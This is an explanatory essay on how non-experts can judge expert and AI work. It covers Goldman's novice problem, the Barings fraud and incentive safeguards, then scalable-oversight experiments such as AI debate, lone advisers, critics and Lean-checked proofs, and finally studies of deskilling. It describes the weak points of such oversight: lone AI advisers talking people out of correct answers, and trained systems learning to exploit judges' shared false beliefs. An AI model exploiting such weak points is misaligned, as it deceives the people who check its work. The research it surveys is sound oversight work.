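When two experts contradict each other about a complaint, the person deciding may understand neither. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked whether a novice could have good reasons for believing one over the other. He identified five sources of evidence, each open to objections.

A novice may be unable to assess a technical claim but still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other keeps avoiding them. Goldman treats this as indirect evidence of who knows more. This evidence can mislead, because a quick and confident speaker may only be better at arguing, and the novice may not know whether an answer met the objection. AI researchers hope that a procedure called debate can help people judge claims in a similar way.

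Agreement from more experts should strengthen a novice's confidence in a claim only if those experts would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each expert judges such claims correctly 80% of the time. One expert's support raises the probability that the claim is true to 80%. Support from three who judged it independently raises it to about 98%, but if two of them merely repeat what the first one said, it stays at 80%. If those two would have rejected an obvious blunder, their agreement raises it slightly. A novice often can't tell how independently the experts reached their views.

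A novice can rely on others' appraisals of an expert, such as degrees, professional licences and the opinions of people who know the field. But the novice then has to decide which universities or professional bodies to trust, and opposing experts may have equally good credentials.

Novices need little technical knowledge to recognize that an expert may be biased. Someone who can't read an X-ray can understand that a dentist earns money from fillings. But an expert with something to gain may still be right, and knowing an expert's interests helps less when two competing experts both have something to gain or when a whole profession shares the same bias.

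Goldman thought an expert's past performance might be the novice's best evidence. Only an astronomer can calculate the date of an eclipse, but on the day anyone can look up and see whether the prediction was right. Enough successes like this are good evidence that the expert knows things the novice doesn't. But some fields rarely produce an event that an outsider can check, and a good record on easy questions may be weak evidence of how well an expert will answer hard ones.

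Goldman concluded that novices can sometimes make a justified choice, but that nothing guarantees the evidence they need will exist. Collecting it may also take more work than a busy patient or manager has time for, so an inattentive novice could miss even evidence that is easy to understand.

### The profits at Barings

In February 1995, the London bank Barings collapsed after its trader Nick Leeson lost £827 million in Singapore. The Board of Banking Supervision's report, published that July, describes managers who were pleased with a profit they didn't understand.

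Leeson was supposed to exploit small differences in the price of the same Japanese futures contracts on two exchanges by buying on one and selling on the other at the same time. This carries little risk because a gain on one position offsets a loss on the other. Instead, he made large bets on the market and hid the losses in an account numbered 88888. For 1994, he reported a profit of £28.5 million when he had lost £185 million.

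A novice applying Goldman's advice would have found Leeson's past performance impressive. But Leeson ran both the trading and the office that recorded and settled the trades, so he controlled the evidence of his own success. Ouchi's boutique owner would have the same problem if the person choosing the dresses also kept the sales figures. In 1994 the bank's internal auditors warned about the danger of Leeson's two jobs and recommended separating them, but managers didn't do so.

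Some of this was a failure of understanding, because the managers responsible for the business knew too little about it to see that such a safe activity was unlikely to earn so much. The inquiry's first lesson was that "Management teams have a duty to understand fully the businesses they manage."

Yet the London office also sent Singapore hundreds of millions of pounds to cover the trades without properly matching the payments to the positions and clients they were supposedly for. Matching them required bookkeeping, not knowledge of futures, and the bank employed plenty of people who could have done it. To that extent, the failure was one of attention, since even a manager who didn't understand the trading could have asked why a business with almost no risk kept needing so much money.

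The inquiry's lesson that managers should understand the business they oversee is sound but hard to follow, because the head of a large organisation can't master everything in it. Putting someone else in charge of Leeson's records would have made the losses much harder to hide, even if his managers had never learned how the trades worked.

### What can replace understanding

Each of these devices lets someone rely on an expert without judging the expert's work directly, provided that something else is in place.

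| Device | What it presupposes | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for results | Someone can prove whether the problem is solved | The outcome is private, delayed or has several causes |
| A record of what the expert did | The record is true, and the client knows what was needed | The client can read the bill but not the diagnosis |
| Competition | Clients can compare quality as well as price | Experts lower quality to match lower prices |
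| Past performance | Someone other than the expert records the results | The expert controls the figures, or results never become clear |
| Complaints | Those affected notice the harm and can object | The harm is invisible, or comes too late to undo |
| Selection and shared values | Someone can tell what the expert really cares about | People learn to appear committed |
| Separating advice from profit | The adviser gains nothing from the sale | The two parties share the proceeds |

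Experiments provide good evidence for the last of these. Kerschbamer and Sutter describe a study by Lu, who told doctors in China that the patient would buy the prescribed drugs either from them or elsewhere. Doctors who expected a share of the spending wrote prescriptions that were 43% more expensive for insured patients than for uninsured ones. Doctors with nothing to gain made no such distinction. Removing the incentive worked without patients having to understand the drugs, but someone had to know who profited from the prescriptions.

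Liability often needs to be combined with this kind of separation between diagnosis and treatment. Dulleck and colleagues point out that when diagnosis is uncertain and patients can sue for too little treatment, doctors have a reason to give too much. Making a dentist pay for missed decay could therefore lead to more needless fillings. A patient could reduce that risk by getting a diagnosis from a dentist who won't do the drilling, but this requires another appointment, and a dentist who fears a lawsuit may still recommend the filling.

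## Helping people judge work beyond their expertise

A second dentist can remove a conflict of interest, and she can also show the patient some of the evidence. If she points out on the X-ray that the dark patch stops inside the enamel, the patient can see part of the reason for leaving the tooth alone. Liability and reputation let people rely on an expert without judging the work, but an aid like this lets them judge some of it.

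Such aids depend on work being easier to judge than to do. For example, most people would need a while with pencil and paper to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but they could check that 83 × 97 is right with one multiplication. Researchers have tried several ways to make harder work easier to judge than to do.

The simplest method is to split the work into parts small enough to judge. The four hundred lines of billing code might divide into reading the charges, subtracting the refunds and adding up each customer's total. A programmer who can't follow the whole program may be able to follow the twenty lines that subtract refunds. But every part can be correct while the program ignores cancelled orders, because nobody wrote a part for them. Splitting also causes more false alarms. A reviewer who wrongly objects to 5% of sound parts will object to at least one part in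 64% of sound programs with twenty parts.

A critic, human or machine, can help by pointing out a flaw. It takes some insight to suspect that a billing program ignores refunds, but once a critic claims that a $50 charge followed by a $50 refund leaves a balance of $50, anyone who can run the program can check the claim. If the critic finds no flaw, that is much less useful, because the work may be sound or the critic may have missed something.

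In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less expert judge chooses between them. The method relies on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie. If a false answer depends on twenty steps, the honest debater only has to show that one of them is wrong, and the judge only has to evaluate that step. Debate fails if the judge can't evaluate even one step, or if the false answer is as easy to believe as the true one.

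With a mechanical proof, a computer checks all the steps, and people only have to decide whether the proof establishes the right thing.

### Debate with human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate with 507 non-experts. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical subjects such as black holes and supersonic aircraft. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research into them and then decided they weren't viable.

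Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, each defended one statement over three rounds, using at most 100 words a round. Participants chose a statement and rated their confidence both before and after reading the debate. The researchers told them not to look anything up. Other participants questioned a single AI adviser assigned to argue for either the true or the false statement, an arrangement AI researchers call consultancy.

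| Arrangement | Right before | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser arguing for one statement | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a different question on the same subject | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then a discussion with other people | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then a discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 57.1% |
| Debate, then a majority vote among three people | 43.1% | 62.5% |
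| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Only plain debate and the two kinds of voting produced a statistically significant gain. Of 92 people, 38 (41.3%) were right before the debate and 53 (57.6%) afterwards. Nineteen switched to the true statement and four away from it. Among the 80 people with a single adviser, 16 switched to the true statement and 18 away from it. Yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, the largest increase of any arrangement without a discussion.

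Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. People who discussed the question with others were right 63.0% of the time after the debate and 62.2% after the discussion. The researchers simulated the votes afterwards by forming 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate and counting their answers. The weighted vote therefore shows what a company could get by combining answers it already has, without arranging a meeting.

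Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, because people did about as well on a different question about the same subject. That evidence is weak because the result was not clearly better than chance and those participants had started close to 50%.

### What 57.6% is worth

Tossing a coin would give the right answer half the time. With 92 people, the true rate of correct answers after a debate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 67%, so the experiment shows that debate moved people towards the truth, but not that they ended up more accurate than a coin toss.

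Part of the gain came from participants recovering from an initial false belief. The researchers wrote plausible falsehoods and balanced the sample so that about half the participants began with a false belief about the general subject, for instance that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Accuracy rose from 20% to 44% among those participants and from 62% to 70% among the others.

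Using a judge like this to filter an AI system's claims would discard many true ones. Suppose a system makes 1,000 claims, 900 of them true, and the judge is right 57.6% of the time about true and false claims alike. The judge accepts 518 true claims and 42 false ones. This lowers the share of false claims from 10% to 7.6%, but the judge also rejects 382 true claims. At the weighted vote's accuracy of 65.3%, 5.6% of the accepted claims are false and 312 true ones are rejected.

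Adding judges helps less than it might, because people who share a false belief tend to make the same errors. The weighted vote was right 86% of the time when most of a group had started with the correct general belief, but only 44% of the time when most had started with the false one.

It may be better to act only on answers these judges feel sure of. Among people who had read a debate, with or without a later discussion, 61.3% were right, rising to 74% among those who rated their confidence at 75 or more. A company could accept those confident answers and send the rest to a specialist, though about one in four of the answers it accepted would still be wrong. This wouldn't work with a single adviser, who made people more confident but not more accurate.

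Debate was designed mainly to train AI systems, and in training, even a slight tendency for judges to favour the truth might add up over many thousands of judgements. But if judges share a false belief, their errors could also add up, because a system trained on their verdicts can learn to appeal to that belief.

The judges read about 600 words and couldn't use a search engine, which might have settled many of the questions in a minute. These limits made the test harder, but the questions were easier to judge because they were factual and none required following a long argument. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no specialist verified them.

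People did better in an earlier experiment about COVID-19 and climate change. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and debate beat a single adviser by 4 to 10%. Judges with mainstream beliefs gained more than sceptics did. Carro and colleagues found the opposite, so it is not yet clear which kind of judge debate helps more.

Carro and colleagues ran the same test with eight AI models as judges. Three small open-source models were much weaker than the debaters, but the gap was narrow for the five commercial ones. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance, and that of the small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. They also told some models to hold a true or a false belief about the subject, to make them more like the human judges. Two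 commercial models then gained 7 and 10 points, while the other three barely changed. Enlarging a panel of AI judges from three to seven didn't reliably help.

"Weaker" is relative here, since Claude Sonnet 4 was right much more often than the people. The models probably knew most of the facts already, and Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information. A company that replaced its human judges with cheaper AI ones would need to test the new arrangement separately.

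### When the checker knows what the machine thinks

That experiment compared debate with a weak baseline. The single adviser argued for a falsehood half the time, so nobody could do well by trusting it. At work, people usually see an AI system's own answer, which they know is right more often than not.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied this more realistic situation. They told participants that an AI system was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and chose questions on which it was right 75% of the time, so anyone who always agreed with it would score 75%. The questions were about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language that hardly anyone speaks.

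In their first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions after talking to GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both answers, much like a one-round debate. This group was right 73% of the time and the other group 69%, a difference too small to rule out chance. Reading both arguments did help when the AI's own answer was wrong, which is the kind of case a company employs a checker to catch, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

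In the second, much more demanding experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers read GPT-4's answer and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of AI-written questions to look into, such as what a particular Lojban word means. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. Specialists judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions would have helped a non-expert, so better guidance might have helped.

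After their research, people in both groups were more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less when it was wrong, so the research was of some use. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people took any support for one of the AI's claims as support for its conclusion. In the Lojban example, a freelancer might confirm that four of the five words in a translation are right and feel surer of the whole sentence, even though the fifth is wrong.

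Lack of effort doesn't explain this well. The freelancers earned $17.50 a question and recorded their screens while they worked. The 39 who could earn another $15 for every correct answer also became more confident in wrong answers. Most of the errors that remained after 20 minutes of paid research probably came from incomprehension, though a few participants may have made little effort.

Ten more people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, and two scored lower than nearly all of the 106. Seeing the answer first may hold back the best checkers and help the weakest. Ten people are too few to establish this, but a company could try asking its strongest checkers to do their research before they see the AI's answer.

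Splitting the answers into parts didn't help either. Recchia and colleagues had one AI model break each answer into facts, checked those facts by automated web search, and had a model combine the results. This method was no more accurate than asking a model the original question.

They also reanalysed the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model beat both the model and unaided people. On the exam questions, participants who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. Many may have relied on their own knowledge when they knew the subject and otherwise accepted the model's answer. This strategy works as long as people know things the model doesn't, so it will stop working as models improve.

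In their AAAI conference paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) cautioned that the null results apply only to these simple procedures and are little evidence about more elaborate ones. A full debate might have done better, but the people judging it would still need to do better than they would by simply agreeing with the machine. Carro and colleagues did not test whether judges could do this.

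### What makes a critic useful

Two 2026 experiments with AI judges give some idea of when outside criticism helps. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model wrote a program or solved a visual puzzle, and a critic could either agree or disagree with the answer. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. The researchers compared this setup with one in which the judge saw only the first model's defence of its own work.

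The critic improved the judge's score, which counts mistakes about right and wrong answers equally, by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. Where the critic helped, it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims, for instance by working through the input that the critic said would break the program.

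In the two critic-judge pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge also did less of its own checking. With one pair of OpenAI models, when the judge reached the right verdict, it had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Instead, it summarised what each side had said. With only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues can't separate the effect of a better critic from that of a more careful judge.

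Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing. Someone designing a check could therefore start with a single independent critique, which takes fewer resources than a debate and is quicker to read. They should first measure whether the critic is better than the checker, and afterwards whether the checker tests the critic's claims. The experiment used only tasks with a definite right answer, so we don't know how well this works for essays or business plans.

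In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two AI advisers cooperate instead of compete. The advisers start with different answers, but both try to find the right one. In each of up to five rounds, they look for the point causing their disagreement, and either may adopt the other's answer. A weaker AI model, acting as judge, then gives the verdict. On 620 expert-level questions where the advisers had disagreed, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with debate.

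Two other figures make the comparison with debate less impressive. Judges who read arguments that two advisers wrote independently were right 57.0% of the time. The better adviser in each pair was right 64.6% of the time on its own, so anyone who knew which adviser was better could have relied on its answer without using the procedure.

The judge's own skill could also hardly affect the result. The advisers ended in agreement in at least 96% of cases, and in the cases the researchers examined, the judge accepted the agreed answer at least 99.5% of the time. If both advisers settled on the wrong answer, nobody was left to object. The method assumes honest advisers, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. It may be a good way to get a better answer from them, but it provides almost no human-style check on what they agree.

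### The test that NYU abandoned

A trial at New York University shows how hard it is to test these methods fairly. Researchers wanted to know whether debate could help people judge work they didn't understand at all. They hired five people who couldn't program, showed them a short program and an input, and asked which of two outputs the program would produce. In some sessions, two AI models debated the question. In others, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

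The researchers gave up after two pilots, each with ten debates and ten single-adviser sessions. On easy questions, the models couldn't argue well enough for the wrong output. One model refused whenever the instructions hinted at deception. On harder questions, the models made too many mistakes whichever side they argued. Before the pilots, the researchers had tried giving the two sides different instructions, but the arguments then differed noticeably in style or formatting. Those differences could have revealed the answer to someone who understood nothing about the code, so both sides got the same instructions in the pilots.

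People with a single adviser were often right, and the researchers saw this as the main problem. An experiment can't show whether debate protects people from being misled if a lone adviser can't mislead them. A high score would only have shown that the models were bad at deceiving people. The researchers therefore did not count the trial as evidence for or against debate.

The same standard is useful for reading other experiments. In the study by Carro and colleagues, the lone adviser talked nearly a quarter of its listeners out of a correct answer, so there was a harm that debate could prevent. An auditor who tests a company's checkers with crude faults has the NYU problem too, because the checkers may pass even if they couldn't catch any fault a capable system would produce.

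The NYU judges could use a search engine but visited fewer than one website per session on average. Having a way to check is not enough if people don't use it or don't know what to look up.

### Explanations that people can check

Whether an explanation helps people notice when a machine is wrong depends largely on how much work it saves them. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it. In the earlier rule that checking is worthwhile when *p* × *r* × *L* exceeds *c*, a good explanation lowers *c*, the effort of checking.

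They tested this in five maze experiments with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw the AI's route highlighted, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

Highlighting the route made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions on large mazes but not on small or medium ones. Some invented figures show why. Suppose the right exit is worth $1 and the person's time is worth 20 cents a minute. Since the AI is wrong one time in five, a reliable check is worth 20 cents. Solving a large maze takes three minutes and costs 60 cents, which is more than the check is worth. Following a highlighted line takes 15 seconds and costs 5 cents, which makes checking worthwhile. A small maze takes only 15 seconds to solve without highlighting,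 so highlighting saves no time.

The other experiments support the same account. People relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them more money and when the explanation was easier to follow. A route written out as "left, up, right, up" contains the same information as a highlighted line, but it is harder to follow because the reader has to trace it onto the maze.

Written reasons for a judgement can have the opposite effect. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment in which 228 people screened 48 entries for a global health competition. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 of the screeners were experts and the rest were volunteers from the wider community. Some screened without AI, some saw whether GPT-4 would pass or fail each entry, and some also read its reasons.

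Across 3,002 decisions, people with AI recommendations were 19% more likely to make the same decision as the AI, especially when it recommended rejecting an entry. The written reasons were supposed to strengthen the screeners' own judgement, but they made people rely on the AI more, and persuasive, consistent reasons had the strongest effect. That wasn't necessarily bad for the competition, because both groups with AI screened better than the people working alone.

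In the maze, a person can tell that an explanation is wrong by comparing it with the walls. But a screener who reads that a health project "lacks a credible plan for growth" has to assess the plan to know whether the criticism is fair, which is the task they started with. Readable prose may then add to the impression that the machine knows what it is talking about, much as incomplete explanations made programmers more confident in the assertion study.

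The maze experiment also gave explanations an advantage, because the researchers designed every wrong route to reveal its error. Real systems can give a plausible explanation for a wrong answer. Before adding explanations to a tool, a designer could show checkers some wrong recommendations with explanations and some without, and add the explanations only if checkers catch more errors with them.

### Proofs that a computer checks

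The strongest aid now available is a proof that a computer can check, because it doesn't rely on persuasion. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The newsletter Understanding AI (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

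A Lean proof begins with definitions and a few basic axioms. Every later step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a small program called the kernel checks that it does. The check requires no mathematical insight and is as strict on the last line as on the first. Someone who read one line every five seconds would need almost twelve years of full-time work to finish the proof, and would also have to understand each line. Because the kernel does the checking, no person has to stay attentive or follow the argument.

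In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities around Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the 17-million-line proof as correct the day after its release, after several independent checks. A 76,000-line version appeared on 25 November. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that computer checks confirmed both versions. The shorter one would still take two and a half weeks to read at five seconds a line, but it at least gives people who want to understand why the hypothesis is true somewhere to start.

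The kernel can't check whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. People still have to do that, but it is a far smaller job than checking the proof. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes complex numbers, each with a real and an imaginary part. According to the hypothesis, every input where the function equals zero, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, has a real part of exactly 1/2. The statement fits in a few lines of Lean, plus the definitions it uses.

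Those definitions need careful reading. For numbers with a real part above 1, the zeta function is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend it to other numbers by a standard method. Suppose somebody formalised only the infinite sum and then stated that all its zeros have a real part of 1/2. The function has no zeros in that region, so the statement would be true simply because no zeros exist to contradict it. Lean would accept a short proof of it, but the proof would establish nothing about the primes. A mathematician could spot the problem by reading one definition, without reading the proof.

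People also have to check that the proof doesn't assume what it is meant to establish. This takes minutes, because Lean can list every axiom a result depends on. After that, they only have to trust Lean's kernel, which is short enough for specialists to examine and which other programs can cross-check.

### Work with no formal statement

Programmers can use the same method on software. For the billing code, somebody could state formally that a customer's balance equals all charges minus all refunds, then have an AI system prove that the code satisfies this for every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs somebody thought of. But if the statement left out refunds, the faulty program would satisfy it, and the proof would not reveal the error.

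Mathematics has an advantage here, because thousands of people know what the Riemann hypothesis means and its statement is much shorter than any proof would be. The full rules for a company's billing might be as long as the code, and only two people in the accounts department may know them all. Programmers missed many wrong assertions even for short functions, so a long specification could easily contain a mistake that everyone assumes has been proven correct.

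For much delegated work, nobody can write such a statement. There is no formula for deciding whether an applicant will be good at the job, whether a tooth will need a filling next year, whether a health project deserves a prize, or what an experiment on a small AI model shows about a larger one. People can agree on every definition and still disagree about these questions, and in some cases events never show who was right.

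Part of the work can often still be checked formally. A company can prove that a program never sends customer data to an outside address, but not that it never harms a customer, because no one has a complete list of what counts as harm. A hospital can have software check every dose against a maximum, while a doctor decides whether the patient should take the drug. Using a machine for the formal checks gives the human checker more time for the rest, where the best help is usually a specific objection that can be tested.

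## When one failure turns into the other

A doctor who leaves dose limits to software has more time to decide whether a patient needs the drug at all. After ten years, the same doctor may no longer notice when a dose is wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose the skills and awareness they would need to take over.

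Boredom can lead to incomprehension in four steps:

1. A person who could do the work hands it to a machine, because the work is dull or the machine is faster.
2. They check the results, find them nearly always right, and stop looking closely.
3. Now that they neither do the work nor examine it, their skill fades. Newcomers never acquire it.
4. Something eventually makes them look properly, and they can't tell whether the work is right.

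The bored expert in the earlier example caught 27 of 100 faults and would have caught 90 by looking at everything. If, after years without practice, the expert recognized only 50% of the faults they looked at instead of 90%, they would catch 15, and looking at everything would raise that only to 50. An employer who puts off dealing with boredom may therefore find that getting the expert to look at everything no longer helps as much.

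### Colonoscopies with and without AI

The best-known evidence of doctors losing a skill to AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, with an average of 28 years' experience. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen. It ran only on some days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the software arrived, when the doctors were still getting used to it.

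| Examinations | Number | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95% range of 1.6 to 10.5. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. The largest falls came at the two centres that started with the highest rates, and unusually high rates tend to drop back by chance. Advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 6 per 100 examinations.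 Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to the software become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it, which would be an attention failure. They also argue that such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in a few months. They use this to dismiss other explanations that depend on the passage of time, but it counts equally against the idea that the doctors forgot what an adenoma looks like.

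*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that tested what happens after AI is taken away. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

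| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did clearly better or worse after using AI than before. Pedersen and colleagues, who include one of the researchers from the Polish study, note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and suggest that any harm may be temporary. Someone who knows the software will be back tomorrow might search less carefully today but search properly again once it is gone for good, whereas a lost skill would be harder to recover.

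But the trial doesn't rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The inexperienced doctors performed their final examinations an average of 17 months after their first, and what they learned in that time could have hidden some harm from the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skills in only one study, the Polish one.

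### Learning to program with AI

There is better evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, with or without an AI chat assistant. All used Python regularly, but none had used Trio. They had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks, and the assistant could write a complete solution to both. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding errors in Trio code, reading it and understanding Trio's main ideas.

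The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.01). It was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill a reviewer of AI-written code needs most. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own. The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

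Screen recordings showed that people used the assistant in very different ways.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
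| Had it write the code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as those without AI. The two people who questioned the assistant about its code took four and a half minutes longer than those who had it write everything, and scored more than twice as high. But the groups were tiny and people chose how to use the assistant, so the best scorers may just have been more curious.

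The experiment measured what people knew within about an hour of starting, so it can't show whether the group with AI would have caught up after a month of using Trio at work. Participants also received a flat $150 and instructions to finish as fast as possible, so they had little reason to learn more than the tasks required. Shen and Tamkin did not test coding agents, but they expect them to reduce learning even more than a chat assistant does, because people who use agents don't have to think so much about what to ask.

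Testing people's unaided skill can be hard because some will use AI even when told not to. In their first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Stricter instructions reduced this only to about 25%, so the researchers moved to a platform that let them record screens.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that controlled experiments have repeatedly found that AI improves people's work while they use it but leaves their later unaided performance no better, or worse. The paper does not take this as proof that AI is eroding skills across whole professions. Its main point is that nobody is well placed to find out. Experiments can measure learning but involve few people, while AI companies' usage data covers millions of people but doesn't show what they have learned. Employers have the same difficulty, because junior programmers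 can deliver working software every week whether or not they understand the code.

### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents erodes the abilities that oversight requires. People who approve an agent's work spend less time looking for evidence, considering alternatives and solving problems themselves. As they get worse at these things, they more often approve work because its explanation is fluent. If developers then train the agent on those approvals, it learns to write confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to skim, which gives its overseers even less practice.

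Some users describe losing their skills this way. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said, "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI." Another thought that anyone who avoided the tools would fall behind those who used them, which suggests that people may expect the loss and accept it anyway.

These accounts, like much of the research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, concern people who have AI do their work, which is different from overseeing it. Someone who reads an agent's code closely and works out why it does what it does is practising, and the two programmers who questioned the assistant about its code scored highest on the quiz. The slogan may therefore be wrong about the cause, since people probably lose more skill by approving work they haven't examined than by examining it.

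Mitchell and colleagues also reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorise, and that agents are improving too fast for people to keep up. This is a reason to doubt that people will adapt without help, but no study has yet followed overseers for several years to see what happens to their judgement.

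A more serious objection is that some skills are not worth keeping. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) point to calculators and autopilots in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the Polish study. When a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and turn to something else. A doctor who no longer has to scan every frame for growths could spend the time exposing hidden folds of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. Van de Sande and colleagues call this "skill reallocation" and argue that it becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the software is missing, faulty or misleading.

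This is right wherever another check replaces the lost skill. Hardly anyone needs to check millions of lines of Lean by eye, because the kernel does it better. The Polish colonoscopy figures are less reassuring. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with the software on, compared with 28.4% before it arrived. The gap could be due to chance, but these figures don't suggest that the software made up for what the doctors had stopped finding. In another letter on the study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov warn that doctors who wait for the software's marks may miss growths that it doesn't detect.

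Before an organisation lets a skill lapse, it should compare how well people perform with the tool to how well they used to perform without it, and ask who would notice if the tool began to fail. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling regular practice with the AI off. Mitchell and colleagues similarly suggest that people alternate between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. Both approaches take time, and patients examined without AI might miss some of its benefit. In their reply to the letters, the Polish researchers described their study as a source of hypotheses rather than firm conclusions, so it is too early to say how much practice doctors need.

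### When people stop reading what they can't follow

Incomprehension can also lead to boredom. A person reads a page of unfamiliar legal terms, gets nothing from it, and skims the next ten. If one of those pages contains a mistake that anyone could recognise, such as the wrong price, they miss it because they are no longer reading closely. This is a failure of attention that began with a failure of comprehension.

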